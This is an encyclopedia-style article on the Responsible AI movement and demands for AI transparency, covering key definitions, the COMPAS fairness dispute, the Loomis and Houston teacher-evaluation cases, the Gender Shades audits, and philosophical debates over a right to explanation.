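# The Responsible AI Movement and the Demand for Transparency in AI Systems

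## What Responsible AI and transparency mean

Responsible AI refers to the principles, practices and institutions intended to make the building and use of artificial intelligence (AI) answerable to ethical and social expectations. The term also refers to the movement behind them, in which companies, governments, researchers and campaigners have taken part since about 2017, often while disagreeing about what the term means. One of the movement's most constant demands is transparency, which means that information about an AI system, how it was made and how it is used is available to people who have a reason to want it. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to help sort people, and those people often cannot find out how a system treated them, either because the organisation withholds the answer or because nobody knows it, including the engineers who built the system.

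### Models that their builders cannot explain

An ordinary computer program follows rules that a programmer wrote. A bank's loan-screening program, for example, might refuse anyone who missed three payments in the past year, and a person who could read the code could find that rule. A machine-learning model is instead a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training program sets. The training program runs the formula on past loans whose outcome the bank already knows, measures how far the predictions miss, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands of repetitions, the formula may predict repayment rather well, although no one wrote a rule for doing so.

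Some models of this kind are easy to read. If the formula multiplies each of five facts about an applicant by a weight and adds up the results, the five weights show how much each fact counts. A neural network, the design behind most current AI, is much harder to read. It passes the facts through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds them up with a fixed offset, typically sets a negative total to zero, and sends the result to every unit in the next layer. A toy network with twenty facts going in, two layers of a hundred units and a single score coming out has 12,301 parameters. The large models behind chatbots have billions. In the toy network, an applicant's income affects the score through all hundred units of the first layer, where it mixes with the nineteen other facts. The engineers can print every parameter and redo the whole calculation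 for any applicant, but they may be unable to restate it as a reason that a person could check, such as an income too low for the sum requested.

In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum (2017) wrote that deep learning, which uses networks of many layers, could not link decisions to inputs in any meaningful way. That claim is too strong today, because researchers have developed many methods for estimating which inputs mattered, with mixed success. In an essay for the prize foundation XPRIZE, Dignum also suggested that developers' pursuit of performance had led to "efficient but very opaque algorithms".

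Opacity, the lack of information about a system, has causes besides complexity. A bank can keep a simple formula secret, or publish it in a notation that only a statistician can read. The remedy depends on the cause. Publishing a formula ends its secrecy, but does not help an engineer who already has every parameter and still cannot follow the calculation.

### Transparency and related terms

The claim that an AI system is transparent is vague unless it specifies who provides what information, to whom, and for what purpose, because changing any of these can make the claim false. For example, a bank might show a regulator how often its lending model errs for men and for women, so that the regulator can look for discrimination, without telling a refused applicant what to change before applying again. Dignum defines transparency as the need to describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms by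 which AI systems make decisions, and to do the same for the governance of their data. This definition is precise about the subject matter but doesn't specify who should be able to inspect it or why.

Suppose a software company builds the loan model and a bank runs it. Disclosure means giving out information about a system, by choice or because a law requires it. The bank does this when it publishes a notice that it scores applicants by computer, along with the model's error rate. Interpretability is how well a person can follow the way a model turns inputs into outputs. The formula with five weights is far more interpretable than the neural network. An explanation is a narrower account, given to a particular person, of why the system produced a particular output. For example, the bank might tell an applicant that two missed payments last spring led to the refusal. An audit is a structured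 check against stated criteria, by insiders or outsiders. An outside firm might test whether the model refuses creditworthy women more often than creditworthy men.

A bank can have any of these without the others. It can use an interpretable formula but keep it secret, or disclose all 12,301 parameters of the network without helping readers understand it. It can commission an audit and not publish the results, or give an applicant a clear but incorrect explanation.

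Accountability requires someone to justify a system's conduct to others who can impose consequences, so information alone is not enough. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) surveys the concept across several disciplines to work out how software agents might hold one another to account. It finds no settled definition; one review it cites counted 113 conceptions in 217 articles on non-governmental organisations alone. It does find a common core, which it takes from the public administration scholar Schillemans. One party reports on its conduct, and the other questions the report, hears the defence, reaches a judgment and decides whether to impose a sanction. Officials in ancient Athens faced a similar process ten times a year, when they had to justify themselves to the assembly and win a vote of confidence. Auditing has separate origins in checking an estate's books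 against clear standards.

On this account, transparency provides only the report. If a regulator finds the bank's figures troubling but cannot fine the bank or order a review of the refused applications, the bank is transparent but not accountable. Dignum uses "accountability" more loosely, to mean the ability to explain and justify decisions, and does not include sanctions in the definition. Much writing on Responsible AI does the same, so an organization that promises accountability may be promising only to explain its decisions.

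Who receives the information matters as much as what it contains, and the loan case involves four groups with different needs:

- **Developers** are the organisations or people who build a model or system. The software company's engineers need detailed records of data and failures in order to repair the model. A downstream developer builds a product on someone else's model, often a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses), and depends on the supplier for facts that it cannot check.
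- **Users and deployers** work with the finished system. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to use, and the loan officer who reads the score is a user. Both need to know when to distrust it.
- **Affected persons** are those about whom a system decides or predicts, and they may never use it. The applicant wants to know about one case, and how to contest it.
- **Regulators and the public**, including journalists and researchers, look for patterns across thousands of cases that no single applicant could see.

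A person can be both a user of an AI system and someone affected by its output, as when they ask a chatbot for medical advice.

### What the label covers

Definitions of Responsible AI differ on whether "responsible" describes only people or also AI systems. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster, 2025) defines it as the practices by which people design, develop, deploy and govern AI systems in keeping with fundamental values, to benefit society and the environment with as little harm as possible. *Responsible AI* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extends the term to the systems themselves. Its definition covers techniques, developers and practitioners, and requires AI systems that can reason about human values and act on them. Ruster's definition fits better with accountability, because a court can fine a company and an employer can dismiss a manager, but neither sanction has an obvious equivalent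 for a model.

Responsible AI covers much of the same ground as AI ethics, trustworthy AI and AI safety. AI ethics is the broader study of right and wrong in making and using AI, and it includes questions that come with no practical checklist, such as whether anyone should build a given system at all. Trustworthy AI, a phrase that a European Commission expert group made popular in 2019, emphasises qualities that would justify relying on a system, including security, reliability and privacy. Critics worry that the phrase blurs the difference between systems that people trust and systems that deserve trust. AI safety, in its narrower current sense, is research on preventing catastrophic outcomes, including the loss of human control over very capable systems. Its boundary with Responsible AI is hard to draw, partly because most company lists of Responsible AI principles also include safety in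 the everyday engineering sense. *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025) places both AI ethics and AI safety under the Responsible AI umbrella, but records a deep divide between them that widened after 2022.

Usage is looser than these distinctions suggest. An umbrella review, which is a review of existing reviews, gives some measure of how loose. In 2025 Reyes-Cruz, Perez Vallejos and colleagues, in *Unravelling Responsible AI*, searched four databases for systematic reviews published between 2013 and May 2024, screened 555 papers and kept twelve. Five of the twelve gave no definition of Responsible AI or of responsibility in the context of AI, though all of them assumed that readers would know what it entailed. Across the set the reviewers found five meanings of "responsible" and "responsibility":

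- accountability for what a system does
- an organisation's commitment to social responsibility
- a set of principles and practices for development
- the proper use of AI, and education about it
- the motives and incentives that lead people to follow the recommended principles

Twelve papers are a small sample. Their subjects included dentistry, auditing and chatbots in engineering courses, and two had little need to define "Responsible AI" because they never used the phrase. But a larger survey gives a similar result. Göllner, Tropmann-Frick and Brumen (2024), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, examined 254 papers, and Reyes-Cruz and colleagues count only five of these that specifically addressed the definition. Göllner and colleagues compared the terms that define responsible, ethical, trustworthy and human-centred AI, and found that 24 percent were common to all four, including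 transparency, fairness and privacy. They propose that responsible AI is human-centred, trustworthy, ethical, explainable, privacy-preserving and secure. This defines the label largely by listing related labels. It also omits transparency, which they treat as a synonym of explainability. In the loan case, that would leave out the error rates and audit results, which a regulator needs most but which do not explain any single decision.

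Tollon and Vallor distinguish four meanings of "responsible AI" rather than trying to settle on one definition. The first is a research agenda, the body of knowledge and skill needed to make AI systems socially acceptable. The second is a governance ambition, which began with companies that wanted to regulate themselves (or felt they had to) and which national governments later took up in their AI strategies. The third is a desired type of product, one that meets certain standards whoever made it. The fourth is a community, or rather many overlapping communities with no single group at the centre.

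The scheme is useful because success in one sense implies nothing about the others. For example, a company can employ excellent researchers and still sell a carelessly made product. Tollon and Vallor are most critical of the idea of a responsible product. A system can be fair, accountable and transparent by the usual tests and still serve an evil purpose. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) satirizes this possibility.

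### Older ideas and a new name

The concern is much older than the label. In a 1947 letter, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, wrote that he would take responsibility for "those to whom I disclose my scientific ideas", and that he would publish nothing that militarists might misuse. Ruster quotes the letter as an early call for scientists to answer for the harms their work might cause. Responsibility in this case meant withholding information, so the later movement's two aims, responsibility and transparency, can conflict. Wiener's 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings* discussed more generally how information technology affects human values.

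Professional bodies focused on the conduct of their members. The Association for Computing Machinery adopted guidelines in 1966 at the urging of Donn Parker, who had remarked that people entering the computer centre "left their ethics at the door". In the 1970s the philosopher Walter Maner named the subject computer ethics and argued that computers created new moral problems. Deborah Johnson, whose textbook appeared in 1985, thought they gave old problems a new form. Donald Gotterbarn, who led work on the Association's 1992 code of ethics, wanted to confine the field to what an individual professional could control. According to Tollon and Vallor, these efforts had limited effect on the industry, partly because software developers resisted becoming a regulated profession.

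Responsible Research and Innovation, a European approach to science policy that took shape between 2011 and 2013, moved attention from the individual to the whole process of innovation. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten described it in 2013 as "taking care of the future through collective stewardship of science and innovation". Researchers were expected to anticipate effects, reflect on their own aims, include the people concerned and respond to what they heard. The approach applied to any new technology, including synthetic biology and software. Reyes-Cruz and colleagues regard Responsible AI as the application of these principles to AI.

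According to Tollon and Vallor, the label "Responsible AI" emerged in 2017 as a "reassuring-sounding banner" for research programmes at AI companies and large consulting firms. Other sources broadly support that date. In October 2017 the consultancy Accenture (2017) announced its commitment to "what we call Responsible AI", which it defined as being fair, accountable, honest, transparent and human-centric. Zhang and colleagues also date the earliest literature to around 2017. The related label "responsible robotics" is older. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, reported the launch of a Foundation for Responsible Robotics in December 2015.

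The claim about who started it is less certain. A month before Accenture's announcement, Dignum, then at Delft University of Technology, had used the phrase in the title of a journal article. In June of the same year, *Responsible Autonomy* (Dignum, 2017) had discussed how to build moral and legal values into intelligent systems. Academics and consultants seem to have taken up the word "responsible" at about the same time.

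Companies could have used the term "AI ethics", since a large academic literature on it already existed when they set up their teams and wrote their principles. Tollon and Vallor suggest that "responsible" suited them better because it implies that the work is good without defining what good means. "Ethics" raises open questions about justice and the good life that a company may have no interest in asking. In their account, ethics also implies hiring people who know about values, rights and politics, whereas a firm can take responsibility to mean following the right process, using tools such as checklists and fairness benchmarks, and can leave that to its existing technical staff.

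Tollon and Vallor offer this only as a possible reason, and they argue from the connotations of the two words, without testimony from the people who chose between them. It helps explain why the label has drawn suspicion of ethics washing from early on. Ethics washing means using ethical statements or bodies to gain credit or avoid regulation without changing conduct. But a broader reading was always available. In 2017, Dignum insisted that Responsible AI was more than ticking ethical boxes, and asked for legislation, education and public participation under the same name.

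## How the movement began: disputes over hidden algorithms, 2013 to 2018

By 2017, when companies and academics took up the label "Responsible AI", people outside the industry had been arguing about particular software systems for several years. Few of these systems were advanced, and some were little more than statistical formulas. They drew attention because they affected people's liberty or jobs while their owners kept the methods secret.

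### The COMPAS risk score

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, designed it to help prison and probation staff decide how to supervise and treat offenders. The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items, which defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. They include questions about past arrests, whether a parent ever went to prison and how many friends take drugs, but none about race. The software produces risk scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low, 5 to 7 is medium and 8 to 10 is high. The company, since renamed equivant, later stressed in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the items identify a person's needs and do not enter the risk score.

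Judges began to use COMPAS risk scores at sentencing. In February 2013 Paul Zilly appeared in a Wisconsin court for stealing a lawnmower and some tools. His lawyer had agreed to a plea deal in which the prosecutor recommended a year in county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for future violence, rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. Northpointe's co-founder Tim Brennan testified on appeal that he had not designed the software for sentencing. The judge then cut the term to eighteen months, which he said was probably what he would have given without the score.

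Zilly's case appeared in *Machine Bias*, an investigation published in May 2016 by the American news organisation ProPublica. Northpointe would not disclose its calculations, so the reporters tested the results. Florida has strong open-records laws, and the Broward County sheriff's office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters kept only the defendants scored before trial, matched them by name and date of birth to public criminal records, and looked for a new arrest within two years. They counted medium and high scores as "higher risk".

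Among defendants with no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants (45 percent) and 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 percent) had a higher-risk score. Among those whom police arrested again, 48 percent of white defendants and 28 percent of Black defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased against Black people.

Northpointe rejected the analysis and judged fairness by whether defendants with higher-risk scores reoffended at similar rates regardless of race, since a judge reads the score to learn how likely a person is to reoffend. In ProPublica's own counts, these rates differed little by race. Police rearrested 63 percent of the Black defendants with higher-risk scores and 59 percent of the white defendants. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers from outside the company, found that COMPAS was calibrated across groups, meaning that any given score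 went with the same rate of reoffending in each group. They argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had relied on faulty statistics and had not shown bias.

### Why the two tests of fairness conflict

Both sides could cite correct figures, because when groups reoffend at different rates, a score that passes one of these tests must fail the other. The table gives an invented example in which the score is perfectly calibrated and the two groups have rearrest rates of 51 and 39 percent, close to those of Black and white defendants in ProPublica's data.

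| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51 | 39 |
| High scores | 70 | 30 |
| High scorers rearrested | 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) |
| Low scores | 30 | 70 |
| Low scorers rearrested | 9 (30%) | 21 (30%) |
| High scores among people not rearrested | 28 of 49 (57%) | 12 of 61 (20%) |
| Low scores among people rearrested | 9 of 51 (18%) | 21 of 39 (54%) |

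A high score means a 60 percent chance of rearrest in either group, and a low score means a 30 percent chance. At those rates, Group A can have 51 rearrests only if 70 people score high and 30 score low. Group B must have 30 high scores and 70 low ones. So the group with more rearrests gets more high scores, and many of these go to people who are not rearrested.

Suppose the designers equalise the error rates instead, so that in both groups 70 percent of the people who are later rearrested and 40 percent of those who are not get a high score. A high score would then mean a 65 percent chance of rearrest in Group A and 53 percent in Group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat the same score differently depending on the defendant's group.

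Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, expressed the conflict as an equation:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of high scorers who reoffend. The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high score, and the false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who get a low one. The equation follows from counting the people in each category. In a group of N people, N × p × (1 − false negative rate) get a high score and reoffend. For each of them, there are (1 − PPV) / PPV high scorers who do not reoffend. Dividing the number of high scorers who do not reoffend by the total number of non-reoffenders, N × (1 − p), gives the false positive rate. If two groups have the same PPV but different base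 rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related theorem about average scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). A calibrated score can have the same average for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average for non-reoffenders in both groups, only if the base rates are equal or the score predicts perfectly. If calibration and equal averages need only hold approximately, the base rates must still be nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. The theorem also applies to risk estimates that people make without a computer.

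Neither proof establishes which measure a court should prefer, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend one. Chouldechova showed that when a high score brings a harsher penalty, people who do not reoffend receive harsher penalties on average if they belong to the group with the higher false positive rate. The base rates are also open to question, because ProPublica and Northpointe both counted arrests, which depend on where police look as well as on who breaks the law. *It's COMPASlicated* (2021) found that datasets of this kind can contain many measurement biases and errors. If policing causes part of the gap in arrest rates between the groups, a score calibrated to arrests will reproduce that part.

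### What outsiders could not settle

ProPublica measured the error rates without seeing the formula, because it had the scores and records of later arrests. It also published its data and code, which let others find its mistakes. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified an error in how the reporters had built the dataset. The error raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 percent but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates that the story focused on.

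The reasons for the scores were harder to establish. ProPublica had also reported that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a higher score after adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later offending. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argued that this analysis mishandled age. Northpointe's practitioner guide gave an equation in which the score for violent reoffending fell by a fixed amount with each year of age. The researchers reasoned that a criminal record could only raise a score, so the lowest score at each age should belong to people with almost no record and show the effect of age alone. If the published equation was right, those lowest scores would lie on a straight line, but they lay on a curve that was steepest for the young. The general score showed a similar bend. After subtracting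 the curve, the researchers found that the scores did not necessarily depend on race.

The researchers could conclude only "not necessarily" because they had none of the items on education and work or on substance abuse, and only Northpointe could confirm their reconstruction. The company replied that the equation was an informal description and that every agency using COMPAS already had full access to the variables and scoring logic. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) answered in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that "the agency" does not include the person being scored.

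Secrecy also hid errors in individual scores. James Rivelli, a Florida man with convictions for aggravated assault and drug trafficking, told ProPublica he was surprised to have scored only 3, since he had spent five years in a Massachusetts prison. He guessed that the county did not count out-of-state sentences, although it was supposed to. An outsider could not tell whether someone had entered his record wrongly or whether the formula gave it little weight.

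### How courts treated secret formulas

Eric Loomis argued in court that the secrecy of a risk-scoring algorithm violated his rights. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and taking a vehicle without consent. The risk-assessment software COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales, and in August 2013 the judge cited the assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and his record, in refusing probation. Loomis argued that due process entitled him to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose formula was a trade secret.

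In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis. Courts had overturned sentences in earlier cases because judges relied on reports that defendants never saw. The court said Loomis's case was different because he had the same copy of the COMPAS assessment as the judge. He could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, and he could argue that other facts made the score wrong. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

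The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Each report also had to warn in writing, among other things, that the company kept the weighting of factors secret, that some studies suggested the scores disproportionately classified minority offenders as high risk, and that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.

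The judge and the defendant had equal access to the COMPAS score, but neither could see how it was calculated. The law professor Brandon Garrett made this criticism, and Rudin and colleagues developed it, arguing that a judge who does not know how much age or past arrests counted cannot work out how far to adjust a score for something it omits, such as a new drug treatment programme. Secrecy also hampered the court. Loomis objected to the use of gender in the score, and the court held that its use promoted accuracy, although the two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the justices had repeatedly asked how COMPAS worked and that "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court had turned it down over her dissent. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June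 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

Teachers in Houston had more success. From 2011 the school district rated them partly with EVAAS, a program from the software company SAS that compared the growth in their pupils' test scores with the state average. The district made low scores a reason not to renew contracts and aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS kept the program secret from both the district and the teachers. The Houston Federation of Teachers sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017).

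In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas started from the rule that a public employee facing dismissal must learn the reasons in enough detail to show any error. Houston's teachers could not check their scores for errors. The district never checked the scores it received from SAS, and it conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having much more access to the code. Checking the data on their own pupils would not have been enough, because each teacher's score depended on the other teachers' scores. The district had also explained that it would not promptly correct a mistake, because rerunning the analysis would cost money and might change every other teacher's score.

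The court relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests after the laboratory had destroyed their urine samples. In that case, a description of the laboratory's methods did not satisfy due process because the controllers needed a chance to test the samples themselves. The judge accepted that teachers had no right to SAS's trade secrets. But if a public agency makes employment decisions with secret algorithms that fall short of due process, he wrote, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

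That ruling let the secrecy claim go to trial and dismissed the others. The judge rejected the claim that EVAAS was too unreliable to be rational, holding that the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. The parties settled in October 2017. According to the national teachers' union AFT, the district agreed to restrict its use of the scores and to pay $237,000 in legal costs.

The cases differ in their facts as much as in their reasoning. Loomis's judge denied relying on the score, while Houston had made a low score an official reason for dismissal. Loomis could also check much of the information that went into his score. Neither court ordered a company to reveal its formula, so a public body could still use a secret score if the score did not decide the outcome.

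### Gender Shades and testing from outside

ProPublica needed a public-records law to obtain its data. Outsiders can test commercial software more directly when anyone can pay to use it, by submitting inputs with known answers and counting the mistakes. *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, used this method to test products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify faces in photographs as male or female.

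Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so good average results could hide failures on darker-skinned faces. Buolamwini and Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and labeled each by gender and by skin type, using a scale from dermatology. The three products identified gender correctly for 88 to 94 percent of the faces overall. Their error rates were at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men, but 20.8 to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women.

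The researchers sent the companies their results before publication. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the versions available in August 2018, and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not covered. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | 2017 test | 2018 test |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
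| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies that *Gender Shades* had named all improved, while the two newly tested companies did about as badly as the first three had a year earlier. This suggests that public naming made a difference, though the comparison covers only five companies and the named ones weren't chosen at random. The named companies also knew what kind of test to expect, so their progress on parliamentary portraits may overstate their progress on ordinary photographs.

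None of this required a company's permission or access to its code. But the method works only where outsiders can submit their own inputs and know the right answers. A teacher in Houston could not enter data for invented classes into EVAAS, and a defendant cannot retake a COMPAS assessment with one answer changed. Outside testing also shows that a product fails but not why, which left the companies to fix it.

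### The research community and the campaigns

Researchers began to organise before most of these cases became famous. In December 2014 Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt held the first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), alongside a large research conference in Montreal. In 2016 participants published *Principles for Accountable Algorithms*, which listed responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness. The participants asked developers to put someone in charge of remedying harm, to let interested outsiders probe their systems, and to publish a social impact statement at launch.

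The US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery followed with seven principles in January 2017. It held that institutions should answer for the decisions of algorithms they use, even when they cannot explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. Houston's school district would have struggled to meet this standard. The council was more cautious about disclosure than the workshop, accepting that privacy, trade secrets or the risk of people gaming a system could justify showing training data only to qualified and authorised people.

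AI Now, a research institute that Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker established at New York University in 2017, called for a much firmer rule in its report that year. It said core public agencies, such as those responsible for criminal justice, welfare and education, should stop using "black box" systems that outsiders could not examine. Buolamwini had founded the Algorithmic Justice League in 2016 to expose bias in software and give people a place to report it. In December 2018 the league helped launch the Safe Face Pledge, which asked companies to keep facial analysis out of lethal weapons and secret government surveillance, and to support independent tests for bias.

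In February 2018 the FAT/ML workshop's community opened a full conference in New York, now called FAccT, which brought lawyers and social scientists together with computer scientists. *Gender Shades* was among the first papers at the conference, which made no common demand. By then the participants disagreed about whether to repair risk scores or resist them. At that year's FAT/ML workshop, Green (2018) challenged the common assumption that technical guarantees of fairness could make such scores neutral tools. He quoted a 2017 statement by several criminal defence organisations saying that concerns about racial bias should not deter the use of risk scores before trial. In 2018 more than a hundred organisations, including the civil rights groups ACLU and NAACP, signed a statement questioning whether the algorithms were fair, as *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) recounts.

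Computer scientists adopted ProPublica's data as a standard test for new fairness methods. According to *It's COMPASlicated*, they often used it without accounting for how criminal justice works. Rudin and colleagues complained in 2020 that much of the literature on algorithmic fairness had grown out of *Machine Bias*, and that almost none of it considered whether the model should be secret.

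## The arguments for transparency and the objections to them

In *The Black Box Society* (2015), the American law professor Frank Pasquale examined secrecy at companies that rate people's credit, rank search results and trade in financial markets. These companies gather detailed records about the public, while trade-secret law, confidentiality agreements and needlessly complicated documents keep the public from learning how they use the records. Pasquale favoured "qualified transparency" over full publication. Regulators and other trusted experts would inspect a secret method on the public's behalf.

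*How the machine "thinks"* (2016), by Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, considers three causes of opacity, and each calls for a different remedy. When someone deliberately withholds information, the remedy is disclosure, if only to an auditor. When readers lack the training to understand code, they need better education, as well as journalists and other experts who can read it for them. When a model is too complex even for experts, the options include testing it from outside, using a simpler one, and keeping machine learning out of some critical decisions.

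A hiring screener, a program that scores job applications, can be opaque in all three ways. If a court orders its maker to publish the source code, even applicants who can read it may learn little. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that the code of a machine-learning system contains the method for learning from data, not the rule the system learned.

### Contesting a decision

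In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled service jobs he was qualified for, and every employer turned him down. Each application included a personality test. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest rating. Behm had recently been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, though nobody had complained about his behaviour at work since. His father, a retired lawyer, complained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that the tests were discriminatory.

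Cases like this support the most familiar argument for transparency:

- People should be able to contest decisions that seriously affect their lives.
- They can do this effectively only if they know the rule behind a decision and the reasons for it.
- When the system is opaque, they know neither.
- So the decision-maker owes them an explanation.

In *The Right to Explanation* (2021), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh discusses Behm's case and argues that people have a moral right to such explanations. On her account, people have a right to a protection if it guards an important and widespread interest against a real threat, if no alternative would protect that interest equally well, and if nobody could reasonably object to the burden it imposes. The interest here is "informed self-advocacy", which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's conduct around them, and getting mistakes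 corrected. This interest is important in institutions that hold power over people who cannot realistically avoid them.

The right to explanation covers two kinds of explanation. People who want to dispute a decision need to know the rule behind it and the reasons for that rule. To do better next time, they need to know what generally leads to a good outcome, such as a lower ratio of debt to income.

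One objection is that people can contest decisions without an explanation. The "red" score alone gave Behm's father enough evidence for a complaint. Vredenburgh replies that most applicants do not have a lawyer for a father and would not recognise such evidence. Someone who learns that they were denied a job because of a poor credit score may not know that the employer was using the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful sign. The reply is plausible, but it supports giving people access to an expert at least as strongly as giving them an explanation.

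The difficulty of providing useful explanations is a harder objection to answer. A short, general explanation may be too vague to help, a detailed one may help only people who can pay an expert to read it, and writing a separate one for each person would burden the decision-maker. Vredenburgh would require only a general description of the decision rule and free access to experts who can apply it to a person's case, as caseworkers do in welfare offices.

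One of her examples is Robodebt, an Australian program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over every fortnight. Suppose someone earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when they claimed benefits. The program would count $1,000 of income in every fortnight of the second half and might demand money back. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could find this mistake in their own cases without further detail about the program.

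Robodebt used a rule that fits in one sentence. A neural network may have no accurate short description, and a simplified one could mislead people into thinking they understand the network. Vredenburgh accepts that the right to explanation would therefore forbid using such a system in some cases, because when the stakes are high and a system hands out penalties or entitlements, people must have the chance to learn how to meet its rules.

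Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. According to a summary by MINT (2025), a philosophy research group with which both are affiliated, they argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Their objection may be strongest in hiring. US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for every refusal, but it generally requires employers to justify a hiring practice only after a suspicious statistical pattern appears. Vredenburgh defends this difference by arguing that a single employer's decision matters less than a single lender's. But Behm faced a personality test at every employer, so the decisions were not as separate as this defence requires.

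### Holding power to account

Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, begins with power instead of the interests of the person affected. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when they cannot do the same in return. His argument has four premises:

- Power is normally permissible only if the powerful follow proper procedures and have the right to exercise it.
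- That right comes from the authorisation of the community.
- A community cannot properly authorise, limit or withdraw power if its members cannot tell how the powerful are using it.
- They can tell only if the powerful can explain their decisions.

Lazar concludes that anyone who exercises power through a computer system must be able to explain it to a reasonably competent citizen. To illustrate why authorisation must be public, he imagines a town that secretly appoints 1,000 litter constables and keeps no record of their names. A stranger orders you to pick up some litter and says he is a constable. Lazar argues that the town has failed to give the constables any authority, because neither you nor any bystander can check the stranger's claim.

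On this view, the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community and less to each individual. They need not explain every decision, as long as they could if asked. They must be able to show which rules the system applied, what data it used, whether it treated like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorised it.

A critic might say that accuracy matters more than transparency. If one medical treatment works better than another and nobody knows why, most patients would still choose it. Lazar answers that the medical case is special because researchers can measure the treatment's success in randomised trials, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors want the same result as their patients. All three conditions are often missing when an agency or a company predicts human behaviour. An employer, for example,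 rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

Lazar's argument applies less directly to private companies. He distinguishes between governments that act in the public's name, companies that do public tasks on their behalf, such as enforcing copyright online, and ordinary businesses that operate only with the public's permission. He thinks an ordinary business must show that it has this permission, but may not have to meet the same procedural standards as a government. His argument is therefore stronger for a risk score used in court than for software a shop uses to screen job applicants.

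Even a good explanation achieves little if nobody can act on it. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies that may follow once someone has given an account: correcting the mistake, punishing those responsible, compensating the victim, and changing procedures to prevent a repeat. They also report a drawback, which is that people who expect to answer for their decisions tend to become more cautious.

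### Seeing a system and knowing how it works

Both arguments depend on the assumption that people who can see how a system works will understand it well enough to challenge it. Ananny and Crawford (2018) criticize this assumption in *Seeing without knowing* and describe ten limits of transparency.

One limit of transparency is that people may see how a system is built without understanding how it behaves. In 2015 Google's photo app labelled Black people as "gorillas". The engineers had complete access to the system but could not say exactly where the error arose. A system that keeps learning from new data is even harder to inspect, because a published copy shows only how it worked when it was copied. People often learn how a complex system behaves by experimenting with it, which they cannot do with a document.

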